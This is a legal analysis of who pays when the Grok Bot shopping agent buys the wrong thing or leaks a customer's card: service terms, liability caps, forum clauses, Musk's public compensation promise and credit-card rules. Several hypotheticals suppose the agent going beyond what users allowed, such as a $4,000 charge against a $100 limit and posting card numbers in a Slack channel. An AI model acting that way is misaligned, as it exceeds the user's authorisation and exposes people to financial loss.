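An individual subscriber's main contract is SpaceXSI's consumer Terms of Service, last revised on October 27, 2026. It covers Grok and the company's other consumer services, and allows extra terms for particular products. Grok Bot has such a supplement, Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, but it does not change who the user's contract is with, so a SuperGrok subscriber still has a contract with SpaceXSI. Someone who gets Grok Bot through a Cursor plan probably has a main agreement with Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and a different liability cap could apply.

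The supplement's "Last updated" line has no date after it, so it is unclear whether the present wording applied on October 15.

X's terms cover the Grok chatbot inside X, which SpaceXSI's own terms exclude. Since October 9, X has made users responsible for features that "perform autonomous actions on your behalf", according to X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026). Booking a flight through the separate Grok Bot app is not a use of X, even though Musk made his promise there. But nearly everyone who replies to Musk on X has an account, and X's terms could affect where they can sue.

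### Mistaken purchases

An agentic action is anything Grok does autonomously on a user's behalf, including dealing with a bank or another company's website. SpaceXSI states, "We are not responsible for User Content or Agentic Actions," and makes the user responsible for the resulting costs. If Grok Bot orders two pairs of shoes instead of one, SpaceXSI's position is that it owes the user nothing for the second pair.

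The supplement is stricter. It treats a user as authorizing both what he asks for and whatever the agent starts by itself within the access he has given it. One sentence makes him responsible for charges from actions that he "authorized or initiated". A paragraph in capitals extends this to every action Grok Bot takes, "whether or not such actions were intended, anticipated, or authorized by Customer", which makes him responsible even for the cost of an order nobody requested.

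Cursor describes approval and automatic review as aids only. The provider also disclaims liability for the reviewing model's mistakes, such as wrongly approving a $4,000 order. Users must apply "appropriate human review" before financial transactions, a condition Musk did not mention.

Customers must also follow the product documentation, including its recommended practices. The documentation now advises against putting payment details in the chat, so a customer who sends a photo of his card, as Musk recommended, may be breaking the contract.

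The supplement's exception covers losses that the provider's gross negligence or willful misconduct directly caused. Under Texas law, which governs SpaceXSI's terms outside Europe, gross negligence generally means knowing about an extreme risk and going ahead anyway. Booking March 21 instead of March 12 would almost certainly not qualify. It might qualify if engineers knew that Grok Bot was posting customers' card numbers in public channels and left it running for weeks. A user would probably need the company's internal records to prove gross negligence, and would have to sue to get them.

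### Does a personal flight count as "internal business purposes"?

The supplement permits customers to use Grok Bot for their "internal business purposes". Read literally, that excludes personal purchases, such as a flight to a family wedding. But the supplement's introduction also provides for "an individual using Grok Bot on their own behalf". SpaceXSI sells the agent to individuals, and Musk promoted it by buying Lego for small children.

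The more sensible reading is that an individual may use Grok Bot for personal purchases, and that the business wording is there because the contract was written mainly for companies. A court would probably be reluctant to let SpaceXSI advertise the agent for shopping and then treat shopping as a breach. The company would also gain little from claiming a breach, since other clauses already make the user pay for the agent's mistakes.

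The phrase fits a work trip better. SpaceXSI also has separate terms for business customers, so an employee who books a flight through an employer's subscription may be under a different main agreement than someone who books it on a SuperGrok plan.

### Leaked cards and claims by other people

SpaceXSI writes that it cannot guarantee that outsiders will never defeat its security measures, and that "you provide your data at your own risk". It excludes liability for losses from hacking unless it was grossly negligent or committed willful misconduct. In the next paragraph, it excludes liability for unauthorized access to its servers and to personal information stored there, with no exception.

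If an intruder copied a card number from Grok Bot's cloud computer, both paragraphs could apply. Courts often interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it, so a user would have a good argument that the exception still applies.

If Grok Bot itself posted the card number in Slack, the post would be an agentic action, because SpaceXSI lists sending communications as an example. The user would then be responsible for it, just as he would be for a wrong ticket. He could also argue that the provider still has its duties over personal data, because the supplement's section on agentic actions leaves them intact. A card number linked to a named person would normally be personal data. How much this argument helps depends on the main agreement and on privacy law.

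Cursor also makes users responsible for removing data and revoking access they no longer need. A customer who deleted a Bot but left a photo of his card on the shared computer would probably be told that he should have deleted the photo too.

Users also agree to indemnify SpaceXSI, which means covering its losses, including legal fees, from claims related to their use of the service. If a husband gave Grok Bot his wife's card and she sued SpaceXSI over a leak, the company could ask him to pay its legal fees and any damages. The indemnity also protects SpaceXSI's parent companies, including SpaceX, which Musk said would make users whole.

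### The cap on a $600 ticket

SpaceXSI limits its liability to the amount the user has paid it or $100, whichever is greater. If the traveler with the $600 wrong-date ticket has paid $90 in fees, the cap is $100, which leaves him at least $500 short.

The $100 cap limits what he could recover but doesn't guarantee him any payment. SpaceXSI disclaims all liability for agentic actions, so it would first argue that it owes him nothing. The cap would matter if a court rejected the disclaimer but enforced the cap.

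| What a court decides | Most he could recover of the $600 |
|---|---:|
| The disclaimer applies | $0 |
| The disclaimer fails, but the cap applies | $100 |
| SpaceXSI was grossly negligent | $600 |
| He never agreed to the terms | $600, if SpaceXSI is liable under ordinary law |

The cap has no 12-month limit on which fees count. A subscriber who had paid $300 a month for three months of SuperGrok Heavy would have a cap of $900, more than the price of the ticket, but he would still have to defeat the disclaimer. It is unclear how much of the monthly fee for a bundled X subscription counts as money paid to SpaceXSI.

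The traveler also lost a $150 hotel night. SpaceXSI separately excludes indirect and consequential losses, meaning losses that result from the mistake but are not part of the purchase itself. A court would probably count the hotel night as one of these. The exclusion has no exception for gross negligence, so on the wording alone he could not recover the $150 even if he proved the company was reckless.

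### The versions of October 12 and October 27

The October 12 version of the terms was in force when Musk made his promise. The next version followed 12 days after the promise, and neither version reflects it.

SpaceXSI's October 27 terms add no purchase guarantee, and they exclude from the contract any "statements or comments made between you and any of our employees or representatives". Musk runs SpaceXSI's parent company, so SpaceXSI would probably say he was a representative. The clause keeps his reply out of the written terms, but whether the reply could bind SpaceX separately is another legal question.

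ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, captured the October 12 version the day after the promise. The site's AI-written summary, in *xAI Terms of Service*, lists the same cap, indemnity, choice of Texas courts and ban on class actions as the later version.

The summary does not mention agentic actions or gross negligence. SpaceXSI's April 10 version made users responsible for their content but had no clause on agentic actions, and its cap had no exception for gross negligence. The company therefore added both between April 10 and October 27. It had probably added the clause on agentic actions by October 12, because X's terms already covered autonomous features three days earlier.

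If it had not, a user who bought a ticket on October 15 would have a better argument. SpaceXSI could still rely on the cap, its statement that it provides the service "as is", and the Grok Bot supplement if that was in force.

The Texas courts clause and the class action waiver were already in the April version, although ConductAtlas lists them among October's changes. The October version added arbitration as a fallback.

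The October 27 rules on courts and arbitration apply to disputes regardless of when the events happened, but the liability clauses have no such wording. A user who bought a ticket on October 15 and kept using Grok could therefore be bound by the older version on how much SpaceXSI owes him and by the newer one on where he can sue.

### Where a user could sue

Outside Europe, users must bring disputes in Wichita County or Tarrant County, Texas, unless their country's law prohibits that. If a court refuses to enforce this clause, the dispute goes to private, binding arbitration in Tarrant County before a retired federal judge.

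Each side normally pays its own arbitration costs, including lawyers' fees, so someone in Oregon with a $600 ticket could win and still spend more than they recover. People with small losses can normally share the cost by suing together in a class action, but users waive the right to join one, as well as the right to a jury trial.

Users have one year to bring a federal claim, or the shortest period the law allows if a court finds one year too short. They have two years and a day to bring a state claim. Both periods start when the event happens, even if the user discovers it later. If a thief waited 14 months after a leak to use the card, the cardholder could have no time left to bring a federal claim.

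The clauses on courts and arbitration also cover disputes with X, Cursor and SpaceX companies, so suing SpaceX instead of SpaceXSI would not move the dispute out of Texas. Users waive the right to join class actions against those companies, as far as the law permits.

X's terms could produce the same result. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service* summarizes dispute clauses that cover SpaceXAI, Cursor and SpaceX. SpaceX could therefore invoke those clauses against an X user who had never accepted Grok's terms, though a court might decide that they do not cover a purchase made outside X.

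### Did users agree to these terms?

The clauses bind a user only if he agreed to them. The safest method for a company is a clickwrap, which requires the user to tick a box accepting the terms. Grok's sign-up page instead had what US courts call a sign-in wrap, a notice that anyone who continues accepts the terms. In California's federal courts, a user who did not see such a notice is bound only if it was reasonably conspicuous and he did something that clearly showed agreement.

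In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a California user accused the company of disclosing private information from his chats to third parties. The company asked to move the case to Texas, but Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on August 13, 2026, because neither the sign-up page nor the chat screen had given the user adequate notice of the terms.

PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* describes a sign-up page with four buttons on a black background. Below the buttons were a line for people who already had an account, empty space, and then the notice in gray text with white links. The judge reasoned that a new user who had chosen a button had no reason to read further.

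The company also argued that Skaggs had agreed again whenever he sent Grok a message, because the chat screen had its own notice. The message box was in the top third of the screen and the notice was at the bottom, with links that were not underlined. The judge rejected this argument too, but she accepted that someone who opens an optional account and uses it repeatedly should expect some terms to apply.

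Devin Rose, the plaintiff in *Rose v. X.AI*, opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok that July. He alleges that he did not realize the subscription would renew, could not cancel it, and paid for three more months. xAI sought private arbitration. Judge Noël Wise refused on October 22, 2026, a week after Musk's promise, but did not decide whether the charges were lawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026).

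Rose had signed up with his email address, using the second of four buttons, and Judge Wise concluded that he had no reason to read the notice at the bottom. She accepted that an uncluttered page makes a notice easier to see. But in the earlier cases the company cited, users also had to acknowledge the terms explicitly. In *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases*, Goldman (2026) thinks those precedents are less decisive than she suggested, so another judge might disagree.

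In a third case, a California judge declined in late September to pause or transfer a lawsuit over sexual deepfakes made with Grok, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In what appears to be the same case, the company had argued that three plaintiffs agreed to X's updated terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers disputed this, partly because the company had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens.

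### Decisions for the company

Musk's companies have won several similar disputes, mostly over X's terms and with stronger evidence that the user had seen them. A judge sent *Eliza Labs v. X Corp.* to Texas in October 2025 because Eliza Labs had not shown "grave inconvenience", according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). Eliza Labs had conceded that it saw the terms, as had Ashley St. Clair, who sued over sexual images made with Grok. A New York judge sent her case to Texas in June 2026. The court refused to delay that transfer, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

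In *Taddeo-Waite v. X Corp.*, the links were blue and sat between the buttons. In *Doe v. X Corp.*, X had also displayed a banner about its new terms for a month. Another California judge followed *Doe* and transferred Anthony Trupia's lawsuit, but Trupia had not opposed the request (Counsel Stack, *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp. et al*, 2026).

On October 15, the day of Musk's promise, a New York judge enforced X's forum clause, which sets where users can sue, in *Chen v. X Corp.* Chen had signed up on a page with a blue underlined link to the terms and later clicked "Got it" on a pop-up about new terms. Goldman doubts that "Got it" clearly signals agreement, and notes that Chen had no lawyer to challenge it.

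None of these decisions settles a Grok Bot customer's legal position, because Grok Bot users sign in through Cursor's login system and the judges examined other screens. A subscriber who ticked a box at checkout, or who admits reading the terms, would have a much weaker case than Skaggs or Rose.

The company could also fix the problem easily. Rob Freund, a lawyer quoted in PPC Land, said a required checkbox would have avoided the argument over design. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* likewise calls the changes needed trivially easy. Those changes would not prove that earlier customers had agreed, but SpaceXSI could ask them to accept the terms again.

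SpaceXSI updates its terms by changing the date at the top of the page and treating continued use as acceptance, which may be another weakness. On August 11, the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court refused to enforce a rent-payment website's arbitration clause because the operator could change it without notifying users. The court applied Maryland law and one judge dissented, so the decision only modestly helps a Grok user under Texas law.

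*Skaggs* and *Rose* decided only where the cases would proceed. But the same reasoning would apply to the liability cap, because a user who never accepted the contract did not accept the cap. The user would then have to show that SpaceXSI was liable under ordinary law.

### What European consumers keep

SpaceXSI has separate rules for consumers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. These rules cover people acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession, so a Dublin resident booking a vacation qualifies, but a consultant booking a trip to see a client probably does not.

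Irish law and courts replace those of Texas, but consumers keep any protection in their home country's law that a contract cannot remove. The indemnity does not apply to them. They also keep the legal guarantee for the service under European consumer law, and can withdraw from the contract within 14 days of entering it.

The liability rule is also more generous. If SpaceXSI has acted with professional diligence, it accepts responsibility only for losses that it caused by breaching the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user signed up. A wrong-date ticket is a foreseeable result of letting software book flights, so the Dublin vacationer could argue for the full $600. SpaceXSI might cite its clause on agentic actions, but it also states that it does not limit its liability to European consumers where doing so would be unlawful.

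## Could a user hold SpaceX to the promise?

If a user read Musk's reply, then gave Grok Bot a card and lost money, he would have a reasonable argument that SpaceX owes him compensation. The argument would be much weaker for someone who made the purchase before the reply or never saw it. Texas law would probably apply, because SpaceXSI's terms choose it and extend that choice to disputes with SpaceX.

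### The contract argument

To win under contract law, the user would have to show that Musk made an offer on SpaceX's behalf, that the user accepted it and gave something in return, and that Musk's words showed an intention to be bound.

An offer must be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken it and what to award. Musk said SpaceX would cover two events, purchase mistakes and card leaks. He gave no figure, but the usual aim of damages is to make someone whole, and judges regularly calculate what that takes. The word "mistake" is vague in some cases, such as the ugly fruit bowl. But a ticket for the wrong date is clearly a mistake, so a judge could enforce the promise in that case without deciding the harder ones.

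The user does not need to have replied to Musk. If an offer asks for an act, doing the act accepts it, and here the act would be letting Grok Bot buy something. But the user must have known about the offer at the time. In *Broadnax v. Ledbetter* (1907), the Texas Supreme Court refused a reward to a man who did not know about it when he caught an escaped prisoner. By the same rule, a Grok Bot customer who first read about the promise after a bad purchase could not claim under it.

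The requirement of something in return, which lawyers call consideration, is harder to meet. The man had already booked the flight when Musk replied, and a past act cannot be consideration for a later promise. If he booked another flight the next week, that purchase could count, because SpaceX benefits when people use the agent more and the user takes a risk with his card.

SpaceX could argue that Musk asked for nothing in return in his October reply. He praised the product and reassured its users, and US courts don't normally enforce a promise that is only a gift. The August promise is stronger on this point because Musk asked Teslaconomics to "Try it out", which he had not yet decided to do. But Musk wrote only "we", so it is less clear who would pay.

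Texas courts enforce promises that people accept by acting. In *Vanegas v. American Energy Services* (2009), employees said their company had promised them 5% of the proceeds if it was ever sold. The Texas Supreme Court ruled that such a promise became binding once they stayed until the sale, even though they had been free to leave at any time.

Musk's company Twitter lost an early ruling in a similar case. Mark Schobinger, a former employee, alleged that Twitter had promised staff half of their target bonuses for 2022 and never paid. Twitter's lawyers argued that this was only an oral promise. Judge Vince Chhabria let the case proceed because the offer became a contract once Schobinger had done what Twitter asked, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Chhabria applied California law and assumed that the allegations were true, as judges do at that stage. Schobinger's case also involved a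 much clearer exchange than a Grok Bot user's would, because an employer offering a bonus plainly wants the employee to stay.

SpaceX could withdraw the offer for future purchases, probably by announcing the withdrawal as publicly as Musk made the promise. Users who had already accepted the offer by making a purchase would keep their rights under it.

### Was the promise serious?

Courts look at how a reasonable person would understand someone's words to decide whether he meant to be bound, so it would not help SpaceX if Musk had privately been joking.

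The classic case of a binding promise to the public is *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1892. The company sold the smoke ball, a device for inhaling carbolic acid fumes. It advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and that it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used one as directed for about eight weeks and caught influenza.

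The company called its advertisement puffery, meaning sales talk that nobody takes literally. The judges disagreed, mainly because of the deposit. They held that Carlill had accepted by using the ball and did not have to notify the company first. The trouble of using it three times a day was enough consideration, and the company also gained from the sales.

In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), by contrast, the customer lost. A television commercial for a loyalty program showed a teenager landing at school in a Harrier fighter jet, with a caption pricing the jet at 7 million Pepsi Points. Customers could buy points for 10 cents each, so John Leonard sent in 15 points and a check for about $700,000. The jet was worth about $23 million. A federal judge in New York ruled that no reasonable person would have thought PepsiCo was offering it. The commercial also referred viewers to a catalog, which did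 not list a jet.

The defense lawyer in *Kolodziej v. Mason* (2014), James Cheney Mason, had told NBC that his client could not have traveled from an airport gate to a hotel in Atlanta in the 28 minutes the prosecution's case required. He said he would pay a million dollars to anyone who could do it. Dustin Kolodziej, a law student, filmed himself making the trip in time and asked for the money. A federal appeals court held that Mason had been exaggerating to make a point about the evidence and that a reasonable listener would have understood this.

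Musk's promise is closer to the smoke ball advertisement. Refunding a $600 ticket is ordinary for a company, unlike handing over a fighter jet. Musk was also promoting a product his company sells and addressing the worry most likely to stop customers from shopping with it. He had made much the same promise seven weeks earlier, which makes it harder to dismiss as a slip.

Musk's promise is still weaker than the one in *Carlill*. The smoke ball company stated a sum, described exactly what the customer had to do, and set money aside, while Musk wrote one casual sentence. He also has a reputation for not always being serious on X. WGBH (2023), covering an earlier offer, noted that he had long used his account "to provoke, joke and troll".

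Judge Alvin Hellerstein dismissed a lawsuit that Dogecoin investors brought against Musk, Tesla and SpaceX over Musk's statements about the cryptocurrency. The judge called the statements "aspirational and puffery" and found that no reasonable investor could rely on them, according to The Block's *Elon Musk cleared in Dogecoin class action lawsuit*. The ruling would help SpaceX less than it might seem to, because Musk was praising Dogecoin's prospects, while the October reply commits a named company to pay if a particular thing happens.

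Courts have also held Musk responsible for his public statements. In July 2026 a federal judge refused to set aside a jury's verdict that he had defrauded Twitter investors (Claims Journal, *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected*, 2026). The case was under securities law, which has different tests, so it shows only that a court won't treat everything he says in public as a joke.

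A Texas judge would probably find that the October reply was a serious promise. The judge would be less likely to find that Musk asked for anything in return, but a user who lost on that point could argue promissory estoppel.

### Relying on the promise

Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce a promise that lacks consideration if someone reasonably relied on it. In Texas, the user has to show that SpaceX made a promise, that it could foresee he would rely on it, and that he relied on it substantially and to his detriment. The court must also find that enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid an injustice.

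Suppose Ana sent Grok Bot a photo of her card on October 14, and the agent bought her a ticket for the wrong date that afternoon. She read Musk's reply the next day. She cannot have relied on a promise he had not yet made, so estoppel does not help her recover the ticket price.

Ben had refused to give the agent his card until he read the reply on October 15. He sent a photo of the card that evening, and the agent bought him a ticket for the wrong date. He has a much better claim, because the promise changed what he did. Musk could also have easily foreseen this, because he had urged his followers a few days earlier to photograph their cards.

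A later leak might improve Ana's position. If she had planned to replace her card and delete the photo, but did neither after reading the reply, she could say that she had relied on it. This would be hard to prove, since a decision to do nothing usually leaves no record. Ben could at least show when he messaged Grok Bot, and a screenshot, a bookmark or a reply under Musk's post would help him show that he had seen the post before then.

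SpaceX would argue that Ben's reliance was unreasonable because the written terms contradict the promise. The Texas Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *JPMorgan Chase Bank v. Orca Assets* (2018), holding that an oil and gas company could not justifiably rely on a statement that conflicted with the written deal, given the warning signs around it. But Orca was an experienced business in a multimillion-dollar negotiation. A consumer who trusts the chief executive over a page of standard terms is acting more reasonably, especially if he has never read them.

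A second obstacle is that Texas courts generally reject estoppel where a valid contract already covers the same subject. SpaceX could cite SpaceXSI's terms as that contract. Ben would answer that his contract is with SpaceXSI, and that he is suing over a separate promise by its parent, SpaceX.

Texas courts usually limit an estoppel award to what the person lost by relying on the promise. That can be much less than the promised amount, but here the two would often be similar. If Ben would otherwise have booked the right flight himself, his loss from trusting the promise is the cost of the wrong ticket, and making him whole would take the same amount.

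### Can Musk bind SpaceX?

SpaceX could argue that Musk had no authority to make the promise. It is not known whether its board ever approved a guarantee for purchases. If it did not, a user could rely on apparent authority, which lets an agent bind a company when the company has led others to believe the agent has that power.

Under Texas law, the company's conduct matters, so Musk could not create authority to bind SpaceX simply by claiming it. SpaceX made him chief executive, and people can normally assume that a chief executive may make ordinary commitments to customers, such as compensating them when a product fails.

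SpaceX's best reply is that the promise was extraordinary, because it had no cap and covered hundreds of thousands of people. A chief executive usually needs the board's approval for decisions that large, such as selling a major division. But a customer claiming $600 had no reason to add up what everyone else might claim.

SpaceX's silence also helps the user's case. Musk made the August promise in public, and the company is not known to have corrected it before he made another in October. The longer a company lets its chief executive offer compensation, the more reasonable it is for customers to assume he is allowed to.

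If a court found that Musk had no authority at all, he might be liable himself, because someone who makes a contract in another's name usually implicitly guarantees that he has the authority. SpaceX might therefore hesitate to deny his authority, since that could expose its chief executive to users' claims.

### The clause on representatives' statements

SpaceXSI's October 27 terms exclude from the contract statements "made between you and" its representatives. Under the terms, such statements also have no effect on "you or us" or on how the customer uses the service. If the clause covers Musk's reply, a user would find it very hard to enforce the promise against SpaceXSI.

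It is less effective for SpaceX, because the terms define "us" as the subsidiary, SpaceXSI. A user can accept that SpaceXSI promised him nothing and still argue that its parent did. The clauses on courts and class actions mention SpaceX companies by name, so the drafters knew how to include the parent. The wording also fits a private conversation better than a public post. Musk was answering one man, so for everyone else his reply was arguably not a statement "between you and" a representative.

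The liability cap is a bigger problem. It also covers claims against SpaceXSI's parents, so even if the promise was binding, SpaceX could argue that the traveler who had paid $90 in fees was owed only $100 for his $600 ticket.

The user would reply that a specific promise to compensate him in full should prevail over a general cap in standard terms, since applying the cap would cancel most of the promise. A judge might well agree if the promise came after the terms, so the date of the purchase matters. Someone who bought a ticket on October 20 can argue that Musk's promise modified the terms then in force, but someone who bought one in November had arguably accepted newer terms that exclude such statements, because he had kept using Grok.

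All of this assumes that the user agreed to the terms. The California judges in *Skaggs* and *Rose* doubted that other Grok customers had agreed.

A clause like this does not automatically defeat a claim of fraud. In *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential* (2011), a restaurant's owners said the landlord's manager had lied to them about the building, which had a persistent sewer smell. The Texas Supreme Court held that the owners could sue for fraud even though the lease stated that it was the entire agreement, because that standard wording did not clearly state that the owners had relied on nothing else. A Grok Bot user would still have to prove that Musk never intended SpaceX to pay, or knew that it wouldn't. A refusal to pay would not prove that on its own.

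### False advertising

Consumer protection law asks whether a statement misled people, so a user might win under it even if the promise is not a contract.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, publishes guides on advertising guarantees in Part 239 of its regulations. Under these guides, a company should advertise a guarantee only if it promptly and fully performs what it has promised. If an advertisement promises satisfaction or a refund, the advertisement itself should make any important conditions clear. Musk's reply contains no conditions, so SpaceX would go against this advice if it later insisted on a $500 limit or refused everyone who had sent a card photo.

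The guides were written mainly for products and are non-binding advice. To act against SpaceX, the FTC would have to apply its general ban on deceptive practices. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Whether a company will cover losses clearly matters to someone deciding whether to hand over a card. Terms on another page do not usually correct a misleading headline claim.

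The FTC also expects companies to have evidence for factual claims before they make them. Musk's "never happened yet" is such a claim, and the agency could ask SpaceX what checks supported it. But consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the agency rarely acts over a single consumer's loss.

A user can sue under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The act prohibits a business from claiming that an agreement, guarantee or warranty gives customers rights it does not give. The user must show that he relied on the claim and that it caused his loss.

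Texas courts treat a broken promise by itself as an ordinary contract dispute, so the user would have to show that Musk's statement was misleading when he made it. SpaceX could help the user show this if it argues that the promise was never binding, because that is close to admitting that Musk told customers they had a protection that did not exist.

A claim under the act has advantages over a contract claim. A user who lost $850 could recover that amount, or up to $2,550 if SpaceX had knowingly misled him, plus reasonable lawyers' fees. The act also limits waivers of consumers' rights. A waiver is valid only if the consumer signed it, had a lawyer and was not in a much weaker bargaining position, and hardly any Grok subscriber would meet those conditions.

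The liability cap could still matter if the user argues that Musk's promise was a warranty and that SpaceX broke it. The company could cite *Southwestern Bell v. FDP* (1991), in which the Texas Supreme Court enforced a contract's limit on damages for breach of warranty after an error in a Yellow Pages advertisement. That precedent would not apply to a claim that Musk misled the user.

A consumer who brings a groundless suit under the act may have to pay the other side's legal fees. Businesses with assets of $25 million or more cannot use the act, which excludes some of Grok Bot's corporate customers. It is less certain that people outside Texas can use it, although SpaceXSI's choice of Texas law would help their case.

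### The 2023 offer to pay legal bills

Musk has made a comparable promise on X before. On August 5, 2023, he offered to pay the legal bills of anyone whose employer had treated them unfairly for posting or liking something on the platform. He added "No limit" and said X would "go after the boards of directors of the companies too", according to Fortune (2023). Within a day, users had reposted the offer more than 100,000 times, but Musk had not explained how to apply, WGBH noted.

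At first, Musk seemed to choose cases by answering people on X. The journalist Volodzko had lost his job at *The Seattle Times* after comparing Lenin with Hitler, and Musk wrote that this "does sound like a good case", according to TheBlaze. Ilya Shapiro, a legal scholar whom Georgetown University had suspended over a post, replied "On it" to Musk's offer the next day, but a week later he told The College Fix that he had not heard back.

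The first reported payment came in November 2023, more than three months after the offer. MRC Free Speech America (2023), an advocacy site that supported the offer, cited a *Financial Times* report that X was defending an Illinois student whose university had threatened to discipline him over his posts. The university does not appear to have been his employer, so X seems to have gone beyond the literal wording of the offer.

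The best-known case is Gina Carano's. Disney dropped the actor from *The Mandalorian* in 2021 over her social media posts. She contacted Musk after his offer, Fortune (2024) reported, and sued Disney in February 2024 with X's support. Her lawyer said X did not ask for a share of any money she won or to be repaid its costs (Daily Journal, *Musk gets nothing for funding lawsuit against Disney, lawyer says*, 2024). Disney settled in August 2025 on undisclosed terms, and Carano publicly thanked Musk, according to TheWrap.

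Disney had dropped Carano more than two years before Musk made the offer, so he did not limit the offer to later events. If SpaceX took the same approach, it would also pay for Grok Bot's purchase mistakes from before October 15.

X also announced it would fund a lawsuit by a worker who said that Block, the payments company Jack Dorsey founded, had fired her over her posts (Morris, *Elon Musk is funding a lawsuit against Jack Dorsey's Block*, 2024). Gene Schaerr, a partner at the law firm that represented Carano, said only that "we'll handle as many as we can" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Favors Conservative Boutique in Actress Fight With Disney*, 2024).

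X kept its promise for at least some people, and in Carano's case paid for a suit against one of the world's largest media companies. Neither the number of people who applied nor the number X turned down is known. No one is known to have sued X for refusing, so no court has decided whether that offer was binding.

This history helps a Grok Bot user in court, because Musk has paid out on a promise he made in a post, which gives readers a reason to take another one seriously. It is less encouraging for someone with a small claim, because the cases X funded were public fights over speech, a cause Musk cares about, and a refund for a wrong plane ticket would bring him little attention.

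Musk's AI company, xAI, did worse on a smaller promise. In early 2026, it offered employees $420 each for their tax returns, which it wanted as training data for Grok. The employees knew whom to ask for the money, but two months later xAI had not paid them, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026). The company was reorganizing, so the delay may have been due to disorder rather than a refusal to pay.

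### Claims so far, and where to send one

No claims under either Grok Bot promise are publicly known, and neither are any payments by SpaceX. Users may have had few losses that their card issuer or the merchant did not refund, or SpaceX may have settled some complaints privately, so the lack of known payments doesn't show that the company refuses claims.

There is no official claims procedure, so the most practical contact is SpaceXSI's customer support at support@x.ai, the address its terms give for questions about the service. Because Musk named the parent company, a user should also write to SpaceX itself. Replying to Musk on X might get a faster answer, since he picked some of the legal cases that way, but the reply should leave out the user's order number and card details.

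The claim should include proof of the mistake and the amount lost, Musk's post, and the date the user first read it, because the contract, estoppel and deceptive practices arguments all depend on that date.

If the user may want to sue under the Texas act, he should send his claim as a formal letter, because the act requires written notice of the complaint and the amount at least 60 days before a suit. He could then sue in a Texas justice court, which handles claims of up to $20,000 and is designed for people without lawyers. SpaceXSI's terms require the court to be in Tarrant or Wichita County. He can also complain to the Texas attorney general or the FTC for free. Neither is likely to recover his $600, but many similar complaints could prompt an investigation.

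## What do the law and the card issuer already cover?

Under US law, a cardholder normally owes nothing if Grok Bot leaks a credit card number and a thief uses it online. But if Grok Bot uses the card to buy the wrong thing, the issuer can probably treat the charge as authorized. The cardholder then has to pay it unless the merchant also failed to meet its obligations.

### The $50 limit on credit cards

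A federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 1643, limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes the detailed rules, Regulation Z, with official comments on how to apply them. One of those rules, *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, defines use of a card as unauthorized if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit.

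Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave, and implied authority is permission that naturally goes with it. If a man asks his sister to buy a train ticket with his card, she has actual authority to buy the ticket and implied authority to pay the booking fee. She would have apparent authority if he had led the railroad to believe she could use the card, even if he had privately told her not to. State law decides whether any of these exists, so the answer can vary.

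Cardholders often owe less than $50 for unauthorized charges, and they owe nothing for those made after they notify the issuer. An issuer can hold them liable only if it has provided a way to identify the card's user, such as a signature or fingerprint. The details on the card don't identify the user, so cardholders also owe nothing when someone without authority uses only those details to order by phone or online.

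If the issuer sues for the money, the statute requires it to prove either that the person who used the card had authority to do so or that the conditions for charging the cardholder up to $50 were met.

### When a thief uses a leaked number

A thief who copies a card number from Grok Bot's cloud computer has no authority of any kind to use it, and the cardholder gets nothing from the thief's purchases. The cardholder owes $0 for anything the thief buys online, regardless of the amount.

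A cardholder who sends Grok Bot a photo of his card is giving the agent permission to shop for him. That permission does not extend to a stranger who breaks in and uses the number, or to a colleague who uses it after Grok Bot posts it in a Slack channel, even if the issuer argues that the cardholder gave the number away by sending the photo.

This protection has no 60-day deadline, but ignoring the bills is risky. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), an assistant had secretly obtained cards on her employer's account, and nobody checked the statements for months. A federal appeals court held that this failure could give the assistant apparent authority to make later charges. A Grok Bot user who overlooked a thief's purchases for a year could face the same argument.

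### When the agent makes the mistake

The issuer's best argument for making the cardholder pay for a mistaken purchase comes from the official comments to Regulation Z. Under those comments, a cardholder who gives someone, such as a relative or coworker, his card and permission to buy things has to pay even if that person exceeds the permission, unless he has told the issuer that the person may no longer use the card.

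Courts have held cardholders liable even when the person they let use the card ignored their limits. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), the cardholder lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held the cardholder liable. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation* (1991), a company let a pilot buy fuel with its card for some flights but not others. He charged about $89,000 for flights the company had not authorized, and it had to pay because the fuel sellers could not have known about the restriction.

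A user who tells Grok Bot to spend at most $100 and gets a $4,000 charge is in much the same position as Martin. The airline or shop cannot see a limit the user typed into a chat.

The official comment makes the cardholder liable regardless of what the merchant believed, even though the user could reasonably argue under general agency law that apparent authority depends on that belief. When Grok Bot types a card number into an ordinary payment page, the airline probably thinks the cardholder is typing, and it can hardly have relied on the authority of an agent it didn't know about.

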